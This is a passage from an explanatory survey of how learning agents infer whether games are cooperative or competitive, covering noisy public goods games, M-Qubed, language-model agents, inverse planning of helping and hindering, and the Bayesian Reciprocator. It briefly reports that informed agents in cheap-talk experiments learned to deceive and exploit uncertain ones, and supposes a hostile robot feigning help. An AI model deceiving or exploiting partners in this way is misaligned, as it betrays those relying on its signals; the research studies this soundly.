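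Slides by a co-author, hosted by CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science, report a different pattern. With single-round games and REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, noise raised cooperation in mixed-motive games and lowered it in cooperative ones. This is consistent with the cutoff at 2, since a self-interested agent at f = 1.5 would never contribute without noise but would contribute 40% of the time with it. In both sets of results, noise made the agents' behaviour more similar across games.

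People may respond differently. Orzan and colleagues cite studies in which such uncertainty reduced people's contributions, but *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?* (2017) found that people contributed as much when the rate of return was uncertain as when it was fixed in advance.

### Reputation and imagined partners

The reputation remedy gives each agent a good or bad mark that its partner can see. An agent gets a good mark if it contributes when its partner has a good mark, or keeps its coins when its partner has a bad one. Any other choice gets a bad mark. When the true f is below 1, the marks don't change, because nobody would benefit from a norm of contributing.

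The intrinsic reward replaces 90% of the agent's payoff with what it would get if its reading of f were correct and its partner made the same choice. Under those assumptions, contributing earns 4f coins and keeping earns 4, so contributing looks better whenever the reading is above 1. When the true f is 0.5, noise pushes the reading above 1 about 40% of the time, which explains why these agents so often contributed in a game where contributions destroy money.

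Both remedies made the agents more willing to contribute in every game, but they also helped the agents tell the games apart a little better. With any rule based on a single reading, cooperation rates at f = 0.5 and f = 3.5 can differ by at most about 55 percentage points. The difference was 31 points with noise alone and 53 with both remedies, because the remedies moved the agents' cutoff closer to its best value.

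The researchers also added "steering" agents, which follow the reputation norm by a fixed rule. When steering agents made up half the population and the learners had both remedies, the gap widened to 76 points. A single reading does not allow a gap that large, which suggests the agents had another source of information. That source was probably the reputations, because the rule that updated them used the true f.

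Agents can change how much they cooperate because what they want has changed, even if what they know has not. In a follow-up, *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) raised each agent's return from the pot to a power β before adding what it had kept. They call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and those with β above 1 risk-seeking. Risk-averse agents cooperated much less, with or without noise. Under noise, risk-seeking agents cooperated more in games where keeping is the better choice. But β also changes what the agents want. At f = 0.5, two contributors get 2 coins each, and an agent with β = 3 values those at 8, twice the value of the 4 coins it could have kept.

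### Noticing a cue and inferring a game

These agents all received a reading of f before they acted, so they did not have to infer it from what happened in the game. They learned in training how to respond to the reading. The networks had no memory, so they treated each reading separately. If the errors were independent, an agent that averaged its readings over 200 rounds could have reduced the typical error from 2 to roughly 0.14.

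Some agents in the 2023 experiments by Orzan and colleagues came a little closer to inference. Each stored its past readings, fitted a statistical model that sorted them into clusters, and gave its network the probability that the latest reading belonged to each cluster. These probabilities are a belief about which game the agent is in, but they still depend entirely on the cue.

Payoffs would have been better evidence. In the two-player game, a player receives 2f coins for each contributor, plus whatever it kept. If it contributes alone and receives 7 coins, f must be 3.5. An agent that could see its partner's action and remember the result could work out f from one such round, and would lose at most 3 coins. But if both players keep their coins, each receives 4 whatever f is. Two wary agents could therefore keep their coins throughout a cooperative game and never receive evidence that they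 were wrong.

An experimenter could separate the two abilities by making the cue misleading, for instance by showing a reading of 3.5 in games where f is 0.5. An agent that only responds to the cue would keep contributing, while one that infers the game would contribute at first and stop once it saw its payoffs.

Agents can also pass information about f to each other. The 2023 experiments and their journal version, *Learning in public goods games* (2025), found that cheap talk raised cooperation when all the agents were equally uncertain. When only some were uncertain, the informed agents learned to deceive and exploit the others.

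### Learning without the partner's payoffs

Crandall and Goodrich removed the cue altogether. Their learner, M-Qubed, has only its own payoffs and its partner's actions to go on. They give an example in which the agent's payoffs are the same in three different games:

| Agent's action, partner's action | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff if competitive | Partner's payoff if common-interest | Partner's payoff if mixed-motive |
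|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a, c** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **a, d** | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **b, c** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| **b, d** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

In any single round, the agent earns 0.3 more from a than from b, whatever the partner does. It should play a in the competitive game, where it can expect 0.3, and in the common-interest game, where it can expect 1. In the mixed-motive game, the partner also does better in a single round by playing c. If they play a and c, the agent gets 0.3 and the partner 0.4, but if they settle on b and d, the agent gets 0.7 and the partner 0.6. The agent can't tell from its own payoffs that b could be worthwhile, so it has to learn this from how the partner responds.

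M-Qubed keeps a Q-value for each of its actions after each possible outcome of the previous round. It normally takes the action with the highest value. If that value is lower than what it could guarantee itself against any partner, it plays the strategy that secures the guarantee, as Littman's foe rule would. Two other features address the mixed-motive problem.

The first is optimism, which means that all the Q-values start at the highest possible level and fall when the learner does worse than they predicted. In the prisoner's dilemma that Crandall and Goodrich used, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 per round and mutual defection pays 0.2. With their discount factor of 0.95, the estimates start at 20, while cooperating forever is worth 12 and defecting forever is worth 4. The falling estimates reach 12 well before 4. If two such learners cooperate at that point, the estimate for cooperating stops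 falling while the others continue to drop.

The second is a limit on losses. M-Qubed adds up how far its payoffs have fallen short of the guaranteed level and divides the total by a fixed limit. It plays its secure strategy with a probability equal to this ratio raised to the tenth power, which is about 0.1% at half the limit and 35% at nine tenths of it. Once the losses reach the limit, M-Qubed plays the secure strategy permanently. This bounds its total loss, so its long-run average payoff cannot fall below the guaranteed level, whatever the partner does. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, an opponent that knew M-Qubed's exact probabilities won almost every round at first, but M-Qubed's average payoff recovered to the guaranteed 0.5 after about 3,500 rounds.

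M-Qubed played ten games against itself and came close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard fair compromise, in nine of them. It fell short in a game where the players must take turns to win, but a longer memory fixed this. Crandall and Goodrich then entered it in a tournament of 17 learning algorithms and 12 games, in which each pair played 300,000 rounds. M-Qubed had the highest average payoff, 0.616, and the runner-up had 0.600. It also came first in the prisoner's dilemma, but its average payoff there was only 0.301, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the payoff for mutual cooperation.

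M-Qubed did badly in games that reward stubbornness. In a coordination game where each player preferred a different meeting point, it came eleventh with 0.666, while an algorithm that settled early on its own favourite scored 0.938. Its openness to compromise was also a disadvantage in pure conflict. In an evolutionary version of the tournament, where successful algorithms spread, M-Qubed died out in random competitive games because it lost a little to the strongest opponents every time it met them. Without its optimistic starting values, it did better in those games but almost disappeared from the common-interest and mixed-motive ones.

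That trade-off shows that M-Qubed does not identify the kind of game it is in. If it did, it could be cautious in competitive games and optimistic in others. Crandall and Goodrich recommend a lower loss tolerance when the designer knows that the game is competitive. M-Qubed learns which patterns of joint play yield high payoffs, even with unfamiliar partners and no label for the game, but it does not estimate whether its partner gains from them.

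*Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games* (2025) similarly assumes that agents see one another's actions but only their own rewards. Its method aims to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. It learns faster by using the fact that in some games, such as the public goods game, only the combined actions of the other players matter. Reaching an equilibrium is a weaker goal than finding a good compromise, since mutual defection is an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

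### Language models that learn their own payoffs

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, considers agents that start without knowing even their own payoffs. All agents see every action, but each sees only its own reward, which includes random noise. Each agent starts with a list of possible strategies for its partner and a list of possible payoff tables for itself, and updates its beliefs about both after each round. It chooses a plan for the rest of the game by applying Thompson sampling to the partner's strategy and its own payoff table together.

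Kang's main theorem for this setting concerns agents that learn to predict the public course of play and eventually respond almost optimally to their predictions. From some round onwards, their play is almost certain to stay close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. A separate result shows that the plans chosen by sampling become almost optimal in this sense, provided that:

- the true strategy and the true payoff table are on the agent's lists;
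- the agent knows the form of the noise;
- the evidence eventually rules out every candidate that would change the values of the agent's possible plans.

The agent must also carry out the plan it selects. Finally, the theorem excludes some of the clearest cases of competition, such as Rock, Paper, Scissors and Matching Pennies, because these games have no equilibrium in fixed actions.

The agent does not need to learn its whole payoff table, because it has no reason to distinguish between tables that give the same value to every plan it might still follow. It also never learns the partner's payoffs, and can reach an equilibrium without knowing whether the partner benefits. Even the payoffs it needs may be hard to learn. An agent that always cooperates never sees what it would earn by defecting against a cooperative partner, yet it needs that figure to know whether cooperation is its best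 plan. The theorem assumes that the agent has enough evidence to answer such questions.

Kang tested the idea with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five games that included the prisoner's dilemma and a market where sellers may offer poor goods. The model either chose its action directly, predicted the partner's next move before choosing, or used the sampling procedure. Kang ran each game 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200 by how often the players followed a specified cooperative pattern:

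| Method | Known payoffs | Unknown, noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct choice** | 0% | 0–10% |
| **Predict, then choose** | 0% | 0–15% |
| **Sampling and planning** | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

All three methods did much better on a looser measure that counted any action consistent with an equilibrium. When the payoffs were unknown, direct choice and prediction both scored 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection also counted as success.

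*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes language models' difficulties in such games to broken links between observations, beliefs and actions. In Kang's procedure, the model identifies the partner's likely strategy from a list, and a program then simulates possible plans and picks the best. Because the program handles the step from belief to action, the high scores reflect the whole system rather than the model's unaided reasoning.

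The agents also had considerable help inferring their own payoffs. For each outcome, the list allowed nine values, spaced half a standard deviation of the noise apart, with the true value in the middle. An agent would need to see an outcome about 24 times to favour its true value over a neighbouring one by 20 to 1. That is feasible in 200 rounds for outcomes that keep recurring, but not for those the players avoid. The prompt also described the cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its partner to follow it.

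## Inferring cooperation and competition by watching others act

An agent can also learn about others before it interacts with them. For example, a robot that is new to a warehouse might watch two others for a minute and see one carry a crate in the direction the other is heading. The new robot has no rewards of its own to learn from, but it can consider which goals would explain each robot's movements.

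The usual method for answering this is inverse planning. A planner takes a goal and works out which actions would achieve it. An inverse planner takes the actions and works out which goals would have made them sensible. To infer a relationship, an observer

1. lists the relationships the actors might have, such as helping, hindering or ignoring each other;
2. computes how a planner would act under each one;
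3. compares the results with what the actors did;
4. shifts its belief towards the relationships that made those actions likely.

### A robot at a junction

The last step is Bayes' rule. If h is a possible relationship, and the observer sees an actor take actions a₁ to a_T in states s₁ to s_T, then

P(h | actions) ∝ P(h) × P(a₁ | s₁, h) × … × P(a_T | s_T, h)

where ∝ means that the observer scales the results to add up to one. The probability of each action comes from the planner:

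P(a | s, h) ∝ exp(β Q_h(s, a))

Here Q_h(s, a) is the actor's Q-value for action a in state s if its relationship is h. The rule is "noisy-rational": the actor usually takes its best action but sometimes errs, and it makes serious errors less often than minor ones. In this rule, β measures the actor's reliability, not the attitude of a bandit. At β = 0 the actor moves at random, and it errs less often as β grows.

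A relationship affects an actor's plan only if the actor's reward depends on how the other agent fares. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes a small grid world, which Ullman and colleagues proposed in 2009, where a robot can push a piece of cheese with its own goal. On each turn the robot receives a bonus of ρ times the cheese's reward. ρ is positive for a helper, negative for a hinderer, and zero for a neutral robot.

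Suppose a robot is moving along a corridor towards a junction while a courier waits at a closed gate. A button two squares north of the junction opens the gate, and a button two squares south locks it. The observer thinks the robot is equally likely to want to help or hinder the courier. The robot loses one point each time step, and β is 1.

One square before the junction, the robot can step forward or wait. Both buttons lie beyond the junction, so a helper and a hinderer would each lose one point by waiting. Each steps forward with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so when the robot steps forward, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

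At the junction the robot can go north, go south, turn back or wait. For a helper, north is best. Waiting scores one point lower than north, and going south or turning back scores two points lower because the robot has to undo the move. The weights are 1 for north, 0.37 for waiting and 0.14 for each of the other two, so a helper goes north with probability 0.61. A hinderer goes north with probability only 0.08, because north is the wrong way for it.

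| Observed move | Probability if helping | Probability if hindering | Odds of helping afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forward to the junction** | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 to 1 |
| **North at the junction** | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.4 to 1 |

After the second move, the observer is 88% sure that the robot is helping, although nobody has pressed a button yet. This confidence depends on β. If the robot were much clumsier, with β at 0.25, the observer should be only 62% sure after the same step north.

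An inverse planner computes these probabilities anew for each scene, so it can judge behavior in an unfamiliar corridor as long as it has the layout and a model of how such robots plan.

### Alliances among hunters

With two actors, an observer only has to decide whether each is for or against the other. With three, two of them may cooperate in order to compete with the third. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, introduced composable team hierarchies to represent such alliances. A hierarchy describes how one player's plan depends on the plans of others, and the observer builds it from three operations:

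- Joint planning treats the members of a team as if a single mind controlled all their moves and maximised their combined reward.
- Best response plans for one player alone, against the known behaviour of everyone else.
- Replacement fixes the behaviour of some players, so that they become a predictable part of the environment and leave a game with fewer players.

Planning produces behaviour and replacement turns behaviour into a smaller game, so the observer can apply the operations repeatedly. To represent player A facing an alliance of B and C, it gives A some simple behaviour, lets B and C plan jointly against that, fixes their plan, and computes A's best response. The observer then treats each hierarchy as a hypothesis h and updates its belief with the formulas above. The level-1 and level-2 learners that faced the foe in the red room come from level-k reasoning, an older approach that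 uses only best responses and so cannot produce a player that gives up some reward to help a teammate.

Shum and colleagues tested the method on nine scenes, each with three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hare stayed still and was worth 1 point to the hunter who caught it. A stag moved away from nearby hunters, and at least two of them had to enter its square at the same time to catch it. It was worth 20 points, which the hunters shared. The first catch ended the game, so a hunter who took a hare also ended the stag hunt for the others.

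Thirty-seven people watched each scene unfold over three time steps and, after each step, rated how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The algorithm rated the same pairs, starting with equal probabilities for all the hierarchies it considered. It agreed with people, often after a single move, on whether all three hunters were cooperating, only two were, or none were. In one scene, a hunter seemed to follow another towards a stag and then turned back for a hare, and that single reversal changed both the people's judgement and the algorithm's. The algorithm was generally more confident than people. In one scene, people recognised a pair of cooperators sooner than the algorithm did, and its judgements moved closer to theirs when the researchers gave cooperation a higher starting probability.

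Keeping a belief over several hierarchies matched people's ratings better than choosing only the most likely one. In a second experiment, people predicted each hunter's next move. The algorithm's predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with people's predictions and were closer to them than a level-k model's predictions were.

The scenes mostly contrasted cooperation with self-interest, since no hunter gained by obstructing another. Cooperating hunters also converged on the same animal, so an observer might have done well just by tracking who was getting closer to whom. For this reason, Shum and colleagues propose harder scenes in which teammates can open doors for each other from a distance. Another obstacle is the number of possible ways to divide players into teams, which grows from five with three players to 115,975 with ten.

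### Friends and rivals under real physics

Grid worlds leave out many of the physical details that make helping and hindering hard to recognise, such as weight, momentum and narrow gaps. In *PHASE*, Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2021) created 500 animations in which two simple shapes move around a room with walls, coloured landmarks and objects to carry. A physics engine governs the motion. The shapes differ in size and strength and see only what is in front of them. In one animation, a weak shape struggles with an object until the other comes to help. In another, the second shape takes the object away.

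Each actor has a social weight α of 1, 0 or −1, which determines its reward:

reward = (1 − |α|) × (success at its own goal) + α × (success at the other's goal) − (cost of acting)

An actor with α = 1 therefore drops its own goal and works toward the other's, and one with α = −1 works only to prevent the other's success. Netanyahu and colleagues classed a pair as friendly if one was helping the other or if both had the same goal, and as adversarial if one was hindering the other or if their goals conflicted. They classed all other pairs as neutral, which gave 200 friendly, 192 adversarial and 108 neutral animations.

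The inverse planner, SIMPLE, estimates both actors' goals, social weights and strengths. It starts with 15 guesses based on visible cues, such as which landmark an actor has approached. It runs each guess through a planner and the physics engine, and rates a guess as less likely the further the simulated paths are from the observed ones. Then it finds a stretch where the simulated and observed paths differ a lot, uses that stretch to make a new guess, and repeats the process for six rounds.

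The test used 100 animations, 80 of them in rooms that did not appear in the training set. Two neural networks trained on 320 others provided a comparison:

| Observer | Relationship correct | Goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 99% | 97% |
| **SIMPLE** | 88% | 87% |
| **Recurrent network (2-Level LSTM)** | 77% | 41% |
| **Graph network (ARG)** | 61% | 49% |

Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* that the human figures are based on the most common answer among several viewers, which makes SIMPLE look worse than it would beside one person. When they showed the same 100 animations to 200 new participants and scored each person separately, the averages were 89% for relationships and 78% for goals. SIMPLE was about as good as one person at recognising relationships, but the most common answer from a group was more accurate than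 either.

SIMPLE also had an advantage over the networks because it tested its guesses with the same kind of planner and physics engine that produced the animations. Netanyahu and colleagues had three people control the shapes in 100 matching scenes, and used the recordings to check that the simulated actors behaved like humans. Running SIMPLE on those recordings would show how much its accuracy depends on having the actors' own planner.

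### Observers that learn from examples

Later networks did better without a planner. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, built SocialGNN, which represents each frame of an animation as a graph, with actors and objects as nodes and a line joining any two that touch. After training on people's ratings, SocialGNN predicted ratings of other standard PHASE animations better than SIMPLE did. SIMPLE did better on the 100 animations with new rooms and behaviours, even though it had not trained on ratings. However, SIMPLE needed thousands of times as much computing power as SocialGNN.

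Viewers evidently judged whether two actors were friendly or adversarial by whether their goals were compatible, which is closer to the game theorist's idea of aligned interests than to goodwill. In 296 of the 500 animations, the simulator had given neither actor the goal of helping or hindering the other, yet most viewers called 80 of these friendly and 120 adversarial. For example, two actors that want the same ball in different corners are competing, even if neither cares what happens to the other.

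Other researchers have since worked from raw video instead of ready-made graphs. In Garcia and Isik (2025), *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, participants watched three clips of real people interacting and picked the odd one out. The researchers used almost 50,000 of these choices to adjust V-JEPA 2.1, a general video model. They trained a simple classifier on top of the adjusted model with 400 PHASE animations. It recognised 81% of the relationships in the other 100, compared with 55% before the adjustment. Human raters agree with each other about 83% of the time.

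A model can do well on average and still fail on the cases that matter most to an agent choosing its partners. Ying and colleagues retrained SocialGNN to predict goals as well as relationships, and examined its results separately for pairs with conflicting goals for the same object. SocialGNN got none of these relationships right and often mistook the rivals for collaborators. Such pairs often end up in a tug-of-war, with both actors attached to the object and moving along with it. A network that relies on contact and motion can have trouble telling this apart from two actors carrying something together.

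SIMPLE recognised 91% of the same relationships, because simulating two actors carrying an object to the same place does not produce such jerky motion. It was worse at identifying each rival's goal, getting 59% right compared with 76% for people. It often inferred that one actor was trying to thwart the other when each was only trying to get the object for itself. An agent that mistook competition for malice in this way might give up on a rival that would have been willing to share.

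Ying and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025, and an inverse planner without physics. SIMPLE was more accurate overall than either, and its probabilities were closer to the spread of people's answers. The planner without physics recognised neutral pairs well, since it could do so by seeing two actors head for different objects. But it identified only 35% of those actors' goals, partly because it could not tell whether an actor was strong enough to move an object.

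People may combine both approaches. Malik and Isik found that SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained some of the variation in people's ratings that the other did not. *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, a brain-imaging study, reports a similar division in neural activity. An artificial observer could use a network for quick first guesses and simulate only the doubtful cases, much as SIMPLE already starts from visible cues.

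### Relationships that a social weight leaves out

All these models represent a relationship as either a number for how much one actor cares about another's success or a comparison of their goals. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* that this misses part of what people infer. Two colleagues may care deeply about each other's success but find it awkward to eat from the same burrito, while two siblings would share one without hesitation. These relationships differ in intimacy, which Chen and colleagues treat as a feature of the surroundings that makes some actions harder, as a wall or a long walk would.

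In their model, a pair chooses among joint actions according to

utility = w₁ × desire × (how far the action satisfies it) − w₂ × effort − w₃ × risk × (1 − I)^γ

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ determine how much each term matters. Risk is how far the action exposes the two people to each other, I is their intimacy on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly intimacy removes the discomfort. At I = 1 the last term disappears, and effort is the only drawback of sharing a burrito.

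The observer can infer any of the unknowns from an action, but one unknown may explain the action in place of another. If two people bite from the same burrito, they are probably close. Sharing is weaker evidence of closeness if they were starving, or if the only knife was at another food truck. If the observer already knows that the two are near strangers, it should conclude instead that they really wanted the burrito.

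People's inferences followed this pattern across six experiments with 1,554 participants. Participants read short stories about two people and gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did. The average changes in their ratings correlated with the model's predictions at about 0.99, and the results were similar for sharing a bed, lending a phone or confiding a secret. The model could not infer intimacy at all without its discomfort term, and with only that term it missed the effects of hunger and of knives being far away.

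These comparisons show that observers need something like the discomfort term, but neither simpler version included concern for the other person's welfare. The claim that intimacy is separate from such concern therefore rests more on examples like the two colleagues than on the experiments. The model also treats each pair as a single planner with shared aims, so it can describe close or distant cooperators but not rivals. An observer looking for partners needs to infer closeness and aligned interests separately, since siblings who share a burrito may still be fighting over an inheritance.

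### What a correct model of the actor is worth

SIMPLE's advantage over neural networks could come from having nearly the right planner or from how it reasons. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison on the simpler problem of guessing where a lone walker is going. The simulated walkers chose among 24 destinations according to fixed preferences, sometimes falsely believing that one was closed, and then took a nearly shortest path.

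A Bayesian observer knew this rule of movement and estimated each walker's preferences from its past visits. A neural network saw the same kind of history but had to learn how walkers move from 2,040 example walks. During training, it also received the walkers' true preferences and beliefs, and it had to base its guess on explicit estimates of both, along with the current path. The table gives the share of destinations that each observer guessed correctly:

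| Share of the path seen | Neural network | Bayesian observer |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| **50%** | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| **60%** | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| **100%** | 55.6% | 93.1% |

Halfway through the walk, knowing the correct rule of movement gave no advantage. Many destinations were still consistent with the path, so both observers relied on what they knew of the walker's habits, and the network had learned those slightly better. Once the whole path was visible, the rule identified the only destination for which that path was a sensible route. However, part of the final gap is due to the network's design. It averages over all the points on the path and receives no signal that the walk has ended, so it makes poor use of the fact that the last point is the destination.

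If the same holds for relationships, a correct planner will help an observer most when it can watch for a long time. An agent that must choose a partner after a few moves may gain as much from knowing how such actors usually behave as from a correct planner. The network's accuracy also held up for walkers not seen in training, at 56.9% with the full path, so it had not just memorised individuals.

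### When the observer's assumptions fail

An observer using inverse planning can misjudge a robot that has false beliefs. Suppose the map used by the robot at the junction swaps the two buttons. If the robot is hostile, it will walk north to what it thinks is the lock, and the observer will be 88% sure that it is helping. The inference is sound given the observer's planning model, but that model assumes the robot knows what the buttons do.

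*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) deals with this by including errors in the model of the actor. In one task, an actor looks for a gem in a maze and sometimes forgets that it will need keys for the doors on the way. People who watched one such actor recognised its goal as soon as it unlocked the first door, even though they knew it could no longer reach it. A version of the model that could not represent slips in carrying out a plan did much worse when the actor made one. An observer that doesn't allow for mistakes may take a clumsy helper for an opponent, since failed help and deliberate hindrance can have the same result.

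The observer can also go wrong by leaving out a hypothesis. Suppose there is a charging point one square north of the junction, and the robot may have a low battery. A robot going to charge would step north with the same probability as a helper, 0.61. If the observer starts with equal belief in helping, hindering and charging, the step north leaves it 47% sure of helping, compared with 88% if it considers only helping and hindering. An observer that left out charging couldn't detect the omission from its probabilities, because they would still add up to one.

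Several researchers now use language models to supply what a designer would otherwise have to list. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a language model suggested other things the pair in each story might have done, usually two to four, and a separate step scored these alternatives for effort and risk. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) replaces the hand-written planner with a language model that estimates how likely each action is under each goal. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) also has the model propose the hypotheses. However, when it compared several language models with an ideal Bayesian observer, it gave them all the same list of hypotheses. The comparison therefore measured how well the models reasoned about given hypotheses but not whether they could think of the right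 ones, which an observer among strangers also has to do.

Finally, inverse planning assumes that the actor isn't trying to mislead the observer. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial routes would break the link between a walker's intention and its path. At the junction, a hostile robot could step north, wait until the courier relaxed, and then turn back. It would lose two points for the detour, not counting the wait, and while it waited the observer would treat its first step as strong evidence that it meant to help.

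## Inferring a partner's intentions during repeated play

A robot that watches others from a distance learns about them at no risk. Once it starts dealing with them, each move earns a payoff and produces evidence about their intentions. Handing the goods to the stranger with the van is risky, but it is the only way to see whether the stranger delivers them.

The agent's own moves also affect how it should interpret its partner's. Suppose two neighbours take turns carrying each other's parcels, and one day one of them refuses. The refusal may be selfish, or it may be a response to the other's refusal a week earlier. An outside observer uses inverse planning to infer what the neighbour wants, but a player also has to infer what the neighbour has come to think of that player.

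### Caring in proportion to belief

In 2025, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, described an agent built for this problem, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values its partners' payoffs, but only as far as it believes that they value others in the same conditional way. Its utility is

Uᵢ = Rᵢ + the sum over all other players j of Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ

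where Rᵢ is the agent's own payoff, Rⱼ is player j's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is the probability the agent gives to j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. A selfish player would put 0 in place of every Bᵢⱼ, and an altruistic player would put 1. Each player intends the action with the highest utility but occasionally takes another by accident.

The agent updates its belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose Alice can pay 1 point to give Bob 3, or keep her point, and that players do the opposite of what they intend one time in ten. The agent's standard prior gives half the probability to its own type and splits the rest equally among the others. If Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, a gift is worth 0.5 × 3 − 1, or half a point, to her, so she means to give. Bob's beliefs about her then change as follows:

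| What Bob has seen | Bayesian Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing yet** | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Alice gives** | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| **Alice keeps** | 17% | 75% | 8% |
| **Alice keeps after Bob kept** | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| **Alice gives after Bob kept** | 17% | 8% | 75% |

Keeping her point counts against Alice if she moves first, but in her favour if Bob has just kept his own, because a Bayesian Reciprocator would have had good reason to withhold a gift from him. Less attractively, a Bayesian Reciprocator also takes advantage of anyone it believes to be unconditionally kind. In the last row, Bob thinks Alice is probably an altruist, so a gift to her is worth 0.17 × 3 − 1 = −0.49 to him, and he keeps his points.

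To judge whether Alice's refusal was justified, Bob needs to know what she believed about him, which depends on what she thought he believed about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this infinite regress by assuming that players know which moves they have both seen. Bob works out what an outsider who had seen only those moves would believe, and uses that as Alice's belief. This takes little computation when every move is either private to a pair or visible to everyone. If different groups see different moves, the number of separate beliefs to track can double with each additional player.

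### When the payoffs change every time

In this procedure, the agent scores each option by its payoffs rather than by a label such as "cooperate", so it can carry a belief about its partner from one game into another. If it is 30% sure of its partner, it values the partner's gain at 30%. It will therefore give up 1 to give the partner 5, which is worth 1.5 to it, but not to give 3, which is worth only 0.9. A refusal to help is stronger evidence of selfishness when helping would have required only a small sacrifice.

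Qi and Vul had earlier isolated this advantage with a simpler agent in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*. Each player maximised its own payoff plus λ times its partner's, where λ was 1, 0 or −1. Some players assumed that their partner chose by coin toss, while others inferred the partner's λ from its choices. These players and tit-for-tat were paired for 100 rounds, with payoffs that changed every round.

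Tit-for-tat took over the simulated population when every round was some version of the prisoner's dilemma, but it quickly lost ground when the rounds could be any symmetric two-by-two game. In the widest range of games, it earned no more than a player choosing at random, because copying the partner's last move is pointless when the same move has different consequences in the next game. The selfish player that inferred its partner's λ came to dominate in this widest range. In the symmetric games, however, about 70% of the final population were selfish players that inferred nothing, partly because the inferring player had no correct model of partners that also made inferences.

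Playing a variety of games also makes hidden motives easier to identify. In the prisoner's dilemma, mildly spiteful and very spiteful players both defect every time, so Qi and Vul's agent could not tell how spiteful its partner was. Its estimates became much more accurate once other games were included.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested their agent in a larger space of such games, the Game Generator. In each game, one player receives a random set of options. Each option takes an amount, possibly zero, from that player's payoff and gives a larger amount to one or more others. The player can also do nothing. The options have no labels and come in random order, so tit-for-tat cannot be defined.

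### Populations and rivals

The first populations contained ten players, each a Bayesian Reciprocator, a selfish player or an altruist. In each generation, one randomly chosen player copied another player's type, usually that of a player with a high payoff. Occasionally, the chosen player switched to a random type instead. When players made accidental moves 2.5% of the time, selfish players did best if each pair played only one or two games, but the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type if each pair played three or more. With nine games per pair, it outcompeted selfish players as long as the error rate stayed below about 30%.

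In another version, no two players met more than once, but others could watch. The Bayesian Reciprocator needed no changes, because it learns from a player's moves towards others in the same way as from moves towards itself. In private play, altruists and reciprocators are hard to tell apart at first because both start by giving. With observation, the Bayesian Reciprocator recognised altruists faster because it could see them giving to players already known to be selfish.

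Cooperation that relies on watching others is vulnerable to observers' mistakes. When everyone could see every meeting, cooperation survived accidental moves at rates above 20%, but selfish players won once observers misperceived 7.5% of moves. A player assumes that its partner has seen the same evidence, so when their observations differ, it will misjudge refusals to cooperate that were justified by what the partner saw.

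The third test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 100, against strategies that researchers had designed for that game. These included always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, a more generous version of tit-for-tat, and an extortionate strategy. Two others had done well in earlier work: win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats a move that scored well and changes one that did not, and Forgiver, which defects only immediately after being exploited. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the cooperative strategies collapsed once errors exceeded about 10%, and constant defectors took over. Adding it sustained cooperation at error rates two to three times as high, and it was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. Constant defection still won when games were very short or cooperation brought little benefit.

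The agent tolerates errors because it acts on a belief about whether its partner intends to cooperate. After a long cooperative history, one defection barely changes that belief, so the agent treats it as an accident. The same defection at a first meeting lowers the agent's confidence in its partner much more. Generous tit-for-tat forgives with the same fixed probability in both cases.

The Bayesian Reciprocator had a large advantage in these contests because its list of possible types included every rival. The results therefore show how much correct inference helps an agent that already knows what kinds of partner exist. Networks trained without a built-in model would have to learn this. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that a player cannot fake the behaviour of a conditional cooperator without becoming one, but none of the rivals cooperated for a while in order to defect later.

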